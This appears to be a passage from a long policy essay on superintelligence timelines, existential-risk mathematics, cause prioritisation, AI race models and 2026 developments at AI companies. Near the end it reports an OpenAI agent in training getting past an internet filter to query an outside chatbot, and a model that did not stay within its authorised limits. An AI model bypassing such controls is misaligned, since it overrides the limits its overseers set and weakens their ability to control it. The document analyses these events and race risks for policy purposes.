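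Schmidt's bet succeeds only if AI becomes capable enough in time, people apply what it discovers, and they can repair the damage done while they waited. His own explanation casts doubt on the second condition. If countries miss their climate goals because they are badly organised, a better battery solves only part of the problem, though clean power that was cheap enough would need much less organising. The damage would also be hard to repair, because carbon dioxide emitted during the wait stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Schmidt compares only two options, betting on AI and constraining it, but a government could also let companies build data centres and make them pay for new clean power.

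Even someone who accepts the bet should discount other work less than might seem necessary. Suppose a programme to clean a city's air would do the same good in each of the next forty years, and there is a 50% chance that superintelligence will make it unnecessary after six. Its expected useful life falls from 40 years to 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 40 = 23, so it keeps 57.5% of its value. A mosquito net that lasts three years loses nothing, whereas a vaccine that needs fifteen years of research could lose half its value or more. An early date therefore gives people who work on other problems a much stronger reason to prefer projects that bring benefits soon than to stop their work.

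### Whether the stakes exceed all others

An existential catastrophe would take away the whole human future as well as the lives of people now living, so many philosophers conclude that even a small reduction in its probability could be worth more than ending poverty. Toby Ord puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, found that under a range of assumptions such a high estimate makes no difference to the argument or weakens it, although most people would expect a high estimate to strengthen it.

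David Thorstad, a philosopher, starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

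Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth this century plus everything that may follow it, which comes to v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whatever the starting risk, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut saves more lives this century, but the survivors face the same high risk in every later century, and the two effects cancel out. Half a century of human life is an enormous benefit, but the gain can never exceed one century of human life, so a project that cuts the risk by a trillionth may do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

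Thorstad then changes the assumptions one at a time. The table applies his formulas to a project that cuts the risk by a tenth, and gives the project's value in present-day centuries.

| Assumption | Risk now 20% | Risk now 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Every century is worth the same | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The tenth century is worth 10 times the first | 0.5 | 50 |
| The tenth century is worth 100 times the first | 4.5 | 49,950 |
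| Equal centuries, and the cut applies to all of them | 0.56 | 56 |
| Equal centuries, and risk falls to 0.1% after two centuries | 16 | 0.2 |

A higher present risk makes the work more valuable only in the last row. That row assumes the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of existential catastrophe is high now but will be very low once this period has passed. The idea is often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations that either learn to control their new powers or are destroyed by them.

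If the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries and the safe future after it is worth V, nearly all of the gain comes from

f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V

The project removes f × r of the danger, but humanity reaches the safe future only if it also survives the other N − 1 dangerous centuries. With a risk of 20% now and 0.1% later, the project in the table is worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries, but only 0.4 if it lasts twenty. (The revised version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, gives 160 in its text for the two-century case, but its table and formula give 16.) The paper compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who has the same chance on every day of this year. The first should do a great deal to survive until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

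Imminent superintelligence seems to put humanity in the position of the first person. If it arrives within decades and settles whether humanity survives, the dangerous period lasts less than a century and can be counted as one (N = 1). The gain is then f × r × v divided by the later risk, where f is the fraction by which the present risk r is cut and v is the value of a century. Doubling the present risk therefore doubles the value of reducing it by a given fraction. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 20 centuries if the later risk is 0.1%, and 200 if it is 0.01%.

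But an early date only makes N small, and doesn't show that the world will be safe afterwards. If a risk of 1% a century remains after superintelligence, the same project is worth two centuries. If superintelligence keeps producing new weapons and new ways to lose control, the danger continues and the project is again worth a tenth of a century. People who argue from the stakes are therefore predicting that a technology dangerous enough to kill everyone will make the world almost perfectly safe for thousands of years if we survive it. Nick Bostrom has described one way this could happen, in which AI puts civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk, though some people would consider that a catastrophe too.

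Thorstad leaves this possibility aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. He looks at three other reasons to expect safety and finds none of them strong enough. Humanity may become wiser and more united, but India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so even a world government would have less than seven times as much reason to prevent extinction as either country. Settling other planets would protect mainly against natural disasters, and Ord estimates only a one in ten thousand chance that these will cause an existential catastrophe this century.

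Thorstad takes more seriously an economic model that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2020. In this model, as people grow richer, they gain less and less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the largest risks come from new technology. He also objects that it assumes societies spend the ideal amount on safety. In 2022 he called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", but in the revised version he says only that it is not well supported.

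*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects to the model on the grounds that advanced technology might create immense welfare in a short time, so the stakes could be vast even if humanity is doomed in the long run. This is a fair objection to treating every century as equal, but it is also an argument for getting the technology sooner, and the paper accepts that speeding up space development might matter more. *Extinction risk and longtermism* objects that the background risk of extinction may be much lower than economists have assumed, and that most catastrophes, including nuclear war, would probably leave survivors. Lower risk makes the future longer and so more valuable, but this reply depends on the optimism about risk that Thorstad says the argument needs.

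A stronger objection is that people don't have to be sure of the time of perils for it to affect the project's value. Suppose someone gives it a 10% chance, and thinks that if it is true the danger will last two centuries and then fall to 0.01%. The project would then be worth 160 centuries, so the 10% chance adds 16 centuries to its expected value, while the other 90% adds about 0.09. A small chance of a long, safe future can therefore account for most of the expected value. Thorstad's argument has force mainly for people who think that chance is tiny or who refuse to let small chances of huge gains determine their decisions. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to let the risk vary over time and the benefit of an intervention fade, which would help people see which of these assumptions matters most.

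### How much the best cause should get

Suppose someone concludes that a pound spent on AI does three times as much good as a pound spent on something else. Whether AI should get all the money depends on how quickly the benefit of extra spending declines.

| How the good done grows with spending | Best split |
|---|---|
| In proportion to spending | 100 to 0 |
| With the square root of spending | 90 to 10 |
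| With the logarithm of spending | 75 to 25 |

At the best split, the last pound does equal good in both causes. With square roots, 3/√x = 1/√y, so x = 9y. With logarithms, 3/x = 1/y, so x = 3y. If AI were ten times as productive, the split would be about 99 to 1 with square roots and 91 to 9 with logarithms. If it were a million times as productive, the other cause would get almost nothing under any of these assumptions, so it matters a lot whether the stakes are astronomical or merely very large. The multiplier also depends on how much a pound changes the outcome, so a problem with a thousand times the stakes gets no extra priority if money makes a thousandth of the difference.

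Giving everything to the better cause is sometimes a small mistake. Under the square-root rule, it achieves about 95% of what the best split would, while an equal split achieves 89%. Under the logarithmic rule, leaving the other cause with nothing would be disastrous, because the first pounds spent there do so much good.

These splits describe everyone's combined spending, so a single organisation may be right to specialise completely. Suppose the logarithmic rule holds and others have already put £60 million into AI and £40 million into the other cause. The next £1 million does 3/60 = 0.05 units of good in AI and 1/40 = 0.025 in the other cause, so a small donor should give it all to AI. If others had instead put in £90 million and £10 million, the values would be 0.033 and 0.1, and the donor should give it all to the other cause. Specialising becomes dangerous when many organisations read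 the same forecast and each assumes that the others will fund the other causes.

### The shift at 80,000 Hours

The careers charity 80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it also researched careers in areas such as global health, nuclear security and animal welfare. In March 2025 it announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to AGI. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three reasons: AGI might come soon, few people were working on the risks, and there was limited time to influence events before governments and companies settled on laws and norms.

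80,000 Hours concentrated its new articles, its research and its search for promising candidates on AI, and raised its standard for listing other jobs on its job board. *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a critical post by a newcomer to effective altruism, puts the AI share of new podcasts and other content at roughly 80%. The charity gave up nearly all new research into careers unconnected with AI, and much of its work on building the wider effective altruism community. It kept its old material online, went ahead with publishing its general career guide as a book, and continued to cover subjects such as biosecurity where AI affects them. It cut most where AI and other work competed for the same people. The staff noted that listing a non-AI job takes little away from finding AI jobs, whereas writing a non-AI article uses time that a writer could have spent on AI.

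Commenting on the announcement from 80,000 Hours (2025), a reader who worked full-time on AI objected that central organisations shouldn't commit entirely to one cause while people remain so unsure which matters most. He cited a survey in which about 30% of the movement's members said they wouldn't have joined had it not focused on the cause they cared about most. Organisers of a student group in Chicago expected to stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice. Another reader asked what would happen to the charity's reputation if AI became impressive but levelled off before it was transformative.

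Some of the argument was about whether the stakes exceed all others. The first reader thought that ranking existential risk above other causes requires giving great weight to people who aren't born yet. Others replied that parents don't need a theory about future generations to fear that AI will kill their children. They are right that the danger can matter enormously even counting only people alive today. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, cutting its risk from 20% to 18% saves 160 million lives on average. But a defender of the original objection pointed out that the dispute was about how much good an extra pound would do, and that a charity fighting disease or factory farming might still do more with it.

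Several readers wanted the AI work to go into a separate organisation so that the old, broader one could continue. The staff answered that founding one would take a lot of work and time, and that the shift was urgent. The belief that superintelligence would come soon was therefore a reason both to focus on AI and to reject a split that would have kept the broader work going. The staff also argued, apart from urgency, that an organisation that wants to do the most good should tell its audience what it thinks the biggest problem is. Other groups were already offering general career advice, and the Centre for Effective Altruism said it would keep supporting the whole range of causes, so the movement remained more diverse than 80,000 Hours.

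One critic complained that the charity was treating the comparison of causes as finished. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that every organisation has to aim at something more specific than "the good". This is true, so it matters what would make the charity change its aim. A forum user, untanglerfish, suggested committing in advance to return to a broad focus if, for example, investment in AI fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. The charity's announcement set no such threshold, but it promised to work out what signs would show that the strategy was going wrong.

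80,000 Hours has since pushed back its forecast. Its page referred to "AGI by 2030" until January 2026, and now refers to AGI within the next decade. In a note, the charity explains that it thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, but puts neither period above 50%. Keeping the strategy may well be right, since a few more years hardly change the case for working on AI, though they do weaken the case against a separate organisation, which would now have more time to become useful.

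### One large project or several

Combining efforts into a single project is worth the sacrifice when a project half the size would achieve nothing. Suppose that training a model takes a year on all the chips a country has, and the country needs it within a year. If two teams share the chips equally, each takes about two years and both miss the deadline. Pooling also keeps the teams from repeating each other's work. But it doesn't speed up work that must be done in sequence, such as a series of six-month safety tests that each depend on the one before.

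With only one project, a single mistake can ruin everything. Suppose one approach to making AI safe has a 50% chance of working, and the same money could instead support three independent approaches with a 30% chance each. The chance that at least one of the three works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Splitting the money remains the better choice until each approach's chance falls below about 21%.

This result depends heavily on the approaches being independent. Suppose all three assume that researchers can read an AI system's goals from its internal workings, which has a 50% chance of being possible. If it is possible, each approach has a 60% chance of working. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or about 47%, which is less than for the single approach. Funders who want protection from their own mistakes therefore need projects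 that rest on different assumptions, not just many grants to people who agree with one another.

The calculation also assumes that one success is enough. If one failure is enough to cause disaster, more projects raise the risk. If three companies each have an independent 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. It can therefore be sensible to want many approaches to safety but very few attempts to build superintelligence. Arguments for a single national AI project often rely on this second calculation, but such a project would usually put the country's safety research under the same management too.

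### From a prediction to a national programme

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose growth model Thorstad criticised, later joined OpenAI and worked on controlling superhuman AI. In June 2024, after leaving, he published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays. He extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He argued that very large numbers of AI systems doing AI research could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and produce superintelligence by the end of the 2020s.

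Aschenbrenner thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. He expected the US government to set up some form of national AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he argued that it should. The project would concentrate the leading researchers, their secret methods and enormous computing clusters behind military-grade security. The country would give up much of the open exchange between researchers and much of the independence of its AI companies.

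His case for a single project depends on using its lead to improve safety. He argued that a country two months ahead of China has no time to stop and fix a safety problem, whereas one that is a year or two ahead can use part of its lead for safety work. This works only if the project's leaders are willing to give up some of their lead and a year of safety research makes a real difference. In a programme founded to win, people tasked with finishing first would decide whether the system was safe and whether to pause.

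Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, recommended in its 2024 annual report that legislators fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, to race for and acquire AGI. The commission used "AGI" to mean AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It wanted the executive branch to have authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement.

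A supplier with a DX order has to fill it before lower-priority military orders and ordinary commercial ones, so concentrating resources on one project might mean that a hospital or a less favoured weapons programme waits longer for chips or electrical equipment. The recommendation gave no budget and no date by which AGI had to be ready, which makes it hard to judge whether the project justified delaying other orders. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Max Tegmark's reply that "An AGI race is a suicide race". It also notes that in March 2025 Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang warned that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage.

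On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The comparison is misleading about the mission's structure. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes the mission as an attempt to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Its goal is not to build AGI, although the department now calls the technology "Super Intelligence".

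Its money has gone to many small teams. Of the 278 projects the department chose in July 2026, universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. The projects range from extracting rare-earth elements to operating particle accelerators, and the largest is a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy. A small team gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*. In October the department announced eighteen more projects, bringing the first year's total to 297 by its own count in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

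Genesis therefore commits to one method, AI, and applies it to many problems. Most of its projects could fail without causing the others to fail, unless AI turns out to be less useful to science than the government expects. In *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told FedScoop that he was asking high-energy physicists to take seriously what AI meant for their own field, not telling them that it was the most important thing in the world.

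FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about fifteen federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission after a year, and companies had promised another $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to models. It also reports that both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and that a Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for work related to the mission. These figures measure money and participation. Nobody has yet shown that the mission has made science more productive, but it would be early to expect that, since most of the small projects last nine months from the summer.

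Whether Genesis takes money from other research is disputed. The president has requested $4.0 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2027, down from about $8.8 billion in each of the two previous years. The foundation is the main federal funder of basic science. Asad Ramzanali, a science official in the Biden administration, welcomed the new grants but told Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, that the country needs to fund both. The foundation paid for decades of the research that led to present AI, and he expects future advances to come partly from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists. Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis.

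The proposed cut to the foundation is $4.8 billion, four times the total requested for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, so the mission cannot account for most of it. If Congress agreed to the cut, protecting the mission would not make up for it. Gil told an audience in April that time is the one luxury the country doesn't have. When people believe that, research that takes fifteen years to become useful is the first thing to look dispensable.

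## How a race changes the risks that competitors accept

A company or government that puts most of its effort into superintelligence usually has a rival in mind. Its leaders may agree that the work is dangerous, and even that everyone should slow down, but they expect someone else to continue if they stop. They then compare the risk of launching their own system with the risk of a launch by someone they trust less, rather than with no launch. A 20% chance of disaster can look acceptable if the alternative seems to be 30%.

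### How much safety a lead allows

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early mathematical model of such a race. Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. The probability that the AI works as intended equals that team's safety level. If it doesn't work as intended, it causes a disaster for everyone.

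The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity. A team doesn't care which team succeeds if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if it is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the follower could overtake by dropping its own to just under 0.4. That would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for letting the leader win, so it would overtake. If the leader chose 0.4, the follower would have to drop below 0.2 to win, and letting the leader win would be worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it would have nothing to gain. The leader can therefore afford a safety of 0.4 and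 no more, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. In general,

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead. In the example, the leader could be completely safe at an enmity of 0.2, but the chance of disaster would be 80% at an enmity of 1. Both teams want to avoid disaster, and the leader would take more precautions if the follower could not exploit them.

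Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, so skill can count for up to twice as much as precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
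| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that can see a rival close behind knows it has to cut precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster because a close rival becomes more likely. But it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than precautions in deciding who wins. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. In that case, with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities of up to 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

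The finding about information implies that inspections meant to calm a race could make both sides hurry by revealing how close a rival is. But the teams in the model can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could build trust, share discoveries or merge their projects, and then agree on more safety than any of them would choose alone.

### What a nearer date changes

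This model does not include when the teams finish, so the chance of disaster in the example is 60% whether they finish next year or in 2060. Anyone who thinks that imminence makes a race more dangerous therefore has to explain how.

Claims that superintelligence is imminent may change what teams believe about their lead. This could make them more careful, because a rival six months behind has little time to catch up if superintelligence is a year away. But few developers know their lead precisely, and one that fears a rival is about to launch may act as if it had almost no lead. If the leader in the example thinks its lead is 0.1 instead of 0.2, it will cut its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster will rise to 80%. Believing that the winner will take everything could raise enmity from 0.5 to 1, with the same result.

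If superintelligence is near, there is also less time to test systems, even for teams that want to, and less time to reach agreements. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate and put into effect would come too late for a race that ends in three years.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, did include the length of the race. They simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to copy the more successful ones. Each round of work pays 4, and the first to finish the last round wins a prize of 10,000. Safe developers spend 1 per round on precautions. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and work one and a half times as fast, but they risk a setback that makes them lose all their winnings.

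In a race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, compared with ordinary earnings of 4. Unsafe developers come to dominate unless the chance of a setback is above about 78%, even though developers would be better off if all were safe once that chance is above 33%. In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so speed hardly matters, and safe developers do better as long as setbacks or penalties for unsafe work are likely enough.

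This supports the idea that a near prize encourages haste, but the result depends on the prize per round. A prize of 100 million after a million rounds would encourage as much haste as the original prize after 100 rounds. People who expect superintelligence to settle the future of the world may therefore race for it even if they think it is decades away. Han and colleagues also conclude that unsafe work is better for everyone when the chance of a setback in a short race is below 33%, because developers in their model lose only their winnings in a disaster. That conclusion would be absurd for a disaster that could kill everyone. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), an overview that includes this work, advises regulators to find out how long a race will last, but adds that they would still have to estimate its risks and gains.

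### Launching at an expected loss

It seems natural to think that competitors would stop if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they wouldn't, if everyone suffers the disaster equally. Suppose that the winner gets a prize V, building the AI costs I, the AI is safe with probability π, and a catastrophe costs each side D. If the winner takes everything, the two sides can expect

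launching first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival launch: −(1 − π)D

The term containing D is the same in both lines, so subtracting one from the other leaves πV − I. A developer who expects the rival to launch will therefore launch first whenever the prize V is above I/π, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the prize is 100, building costs 10, a catastrophe means a loss of 200, and there is a 60% chance that a launch is safe. Launching is then worth 60 − 80 − 10 = −30, while letting the rival launch is worth −80. Each side therefore prefers to launch, although it expects to lose by doing so. Launching beats following for any prize above about 17, but it brings an expected gain only if the prize is above 150. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, the bottom of the range stays at 17 and the top rises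 to 683, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring either side. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where the side that waits survives, so a more destructive war gives each side a stronger reason not to start one.

The result assumes that the rival will launch anyway. If neither side launches, both get 0, which is better than −30. Suppose that if this side held back, the rival would launch with probability p, and otherwise nobody would. Holding back is then worth −80p on average, so launching is better only if p is above 37.5%. If the catastrophe were a loss of 1,000, launching would be worth −350 and holding back −400p, so p would have to be above 87.5%. The size of the catastrophe therefore does deter people who think their rival might wait. People who say "If we don't, they will" are claiming that p is close to 1, and anyone who believes that superintelligence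 is both imminent and inevitable has already accepted that claim.

Tan makes this assumption openly, because the model describes a race already under way. In a RAND study that Tan discusses, Abraham, Kavner and Moon looked at the choice before a race begins. They found that both sides can stably choose caution if misaligned AI would harm them more than coming first would benefit them.

In Tan's model, the chance that the AI is safe after t years of safety research is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ measures how fast researchers learn. If λ is 0.3, finishing after one year instead of three lowers that chance from 59% to 26%. The chance of catastrophe therefore rises from 41% to 74%, and the developers may still launch the AI.

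Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they change neither the prize nor the shared loss. One alternative is to require the developer who launches to post a deposit, which it forfeits if it hasn't obtained an independent safety certificate. To remove the problem completely, the deposit would have to be twice the loss each side would suffer in a catastrophe, and Tan admits that nobody could pay this if the catastrophe were global ruin. Another alternative is to share the prize. In the example, the loser of the race would need to receive about 47% of it. Companies might conceivably agree to this, but a country can't easily share military dominance with the rival it hopes to dominate.

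### When the competitors are states

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the usual premises for an American race to superintelligence and argue that they are reasons not to race. The premises are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If so, China also has reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. The United States could avoid this danger only if China failed to see what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China expected to win, in which case the United States might well lose.

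Katzke and Futerman add that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. That military advantage would also have to come from a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match gradual progress, and control would be hardest to keep during such a leap. Even if the government kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to dominate their own country.

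Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Tan's model has the same structure with the numbers above, since holding back is better if the rival will wait (0 against −30) and launching is better if it won't (−30 against −80). The practical disagreement is about whether states can find out in time that their rivals are waiting. Katzke and Futerman think they can, because inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the industry's most advanced systems are also its commercial products. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium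 on superintelligence.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to restrain one another through threats. They think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training, then launch cyberattacks on its power or cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Knowing this, no state would expect to finish such a project, so none would gain much by rushing. They believe the leading powers are already in this position, and recommend making it more stable by building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

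They fear that without something of this kind, officials might accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control to avoid falling behind. For comparison, they recount that the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times that limit.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are less sure that sabotage would work or that states would attempt it. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war with another over work that appears harmless, though they think an obvious intelligence explosion could change that. The three risks in the title are that the United States loses the race, that it provokes a war, and that humans lose control of the result.

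Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. This makes a preventive war less likely, but it also leads governments to neglect the danger of losing control of such a system. A campaigner who convinces a government that superintelligence is a year away may therefore get more money for safety research, or may give its generals a reason to attack a rival before it is too late.

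### How talk of a race can start one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. The description could encourage developers to neglect safety, make other countries feel insecure, and so help start the race it described. In the example above, a government that puts the chance of its rival launching at 20% should hold back. If the rival's leaders keep announcing that whoever wins AI wins everything, the government might raise its estimate to 50%, and joining the race would become its best choice. The rival could then cite this response as proof that it had been right.

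Something similar happened with nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the United States was ahead, but it still built about a thousand land-based missiles during the 1960s.

Rendall and colleagues think that American talk about AI carries the same danger. They see no clear sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's more recent conclusion that "US-associated actors" have created and promoted almost all of the story that it is. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government treats their competitors as a national threat. The United States has not consistently behaved as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China.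 But a country that was racing secretly would also avoid saying so, so China's public conduct is limited evidence. American companies are also competing with one another, regardless of what is said about China.

### The case for a careful leader

People who accept that racing is dangerous may still want the most careful developer to win. Armstrong's formula supports part of this view, because a lead of 0.5 with an enmity of 0.5 allows complete safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a similar case for a large American lead. Many of the Anthropic employees whom Jacob Coxon described when he resigned seem to reason this way about their company. If a careful developer would have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one 50%, it matters a great deal which one builds superintelligence first.

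Tan calls the extra reason to launch the "saviour premium". It equals the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference in safety, so in the example it is 200 × 0.1 = 20. This is more than the 10 that the AI costs to build, so the careful developer would launch first even if the AI were worth nothing. The worse the developer believes a catastrophe would be, the stronger its reason to hurry. The premium is a real benefit if the developer is right about its rivals. Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified taking part by claiming that they would handle the technology more safely than somebody else, but they can't all be the safest.

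A developer that really is more careful may also fail to reduce the danger if it makes the race shorter. On Tan's learning curve, a careless developer that learns at a rate of 0.3 a year and launches after four years has a 1 − e^(−1.2) ≈ 70% chance of building a safe AI. A careful developer that learns at a rate of 0.4 but has to launch after three years to win has the same chance, so shortening the race by a year cancels its whole advantage. It would reduce the danger only if it brought the launch forward by less than a year.

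Rendall and colleagues object to Aschenbrenner's version on other grounds. He seems to assume that China would not attack before the Americans built superintelligence, and that Washington would use its lead to work on safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator in the United States. The argument for a careful leader therefore depends on how developers behave once they are ahead, including whether they will give up some of their lead when something goes wrong.

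### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to Armstrong's formula, in which a developer can be only as safe as its lead allows. Competition therefore raised the risk Anthropic was prepared to accept, even if a defender could rightly reply that stopping while others were close behind would lose the company its influence and hardly delay anything.

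In the summer, however, both leading companies held back some of their work. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that after the Hugging Face attack it stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

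OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company would pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

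OpenAI's competitors went ahead with new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by the end of the month it was first in the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, though with restricted access at first. OpenAI therefore held back a model just after a rival had overtaken it, which is hard to explain if fear of losing always makes developers less careful.

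It also counts against Tan's prediction that a serious but limited accident would do little to slow a race and might speed it up. But Tan allows an exception when the accident puts the developer at a disadvantage that its rivals don't share, because that disadvantage doesn't cancel out. OpenAI had such disadvantages, since it faced a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face attack (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026) and a model that ignores its limits is hard to sell.

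The pauses were also short or partial. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after saying it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk, although only a small group of testers got access to its full hacking abilities. A developer that accepts a few weeks' delay to fix a known fault might still refuse a year's delay over a danger that nobody has yet observed.

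The promises to admit outside evaluators fit Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma better. When Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them on 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). If both companies accept the same burden, neither loses ground to the other. The evaluators could also give each company better reason to believe that the other is keeping its word. They would have to be careful about what they disclose, because Armstrong found that developers who know exactly how close their rivals are may take more risks. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem in inspections between states by using an AI inspector that reports only whether a project is following the rules.

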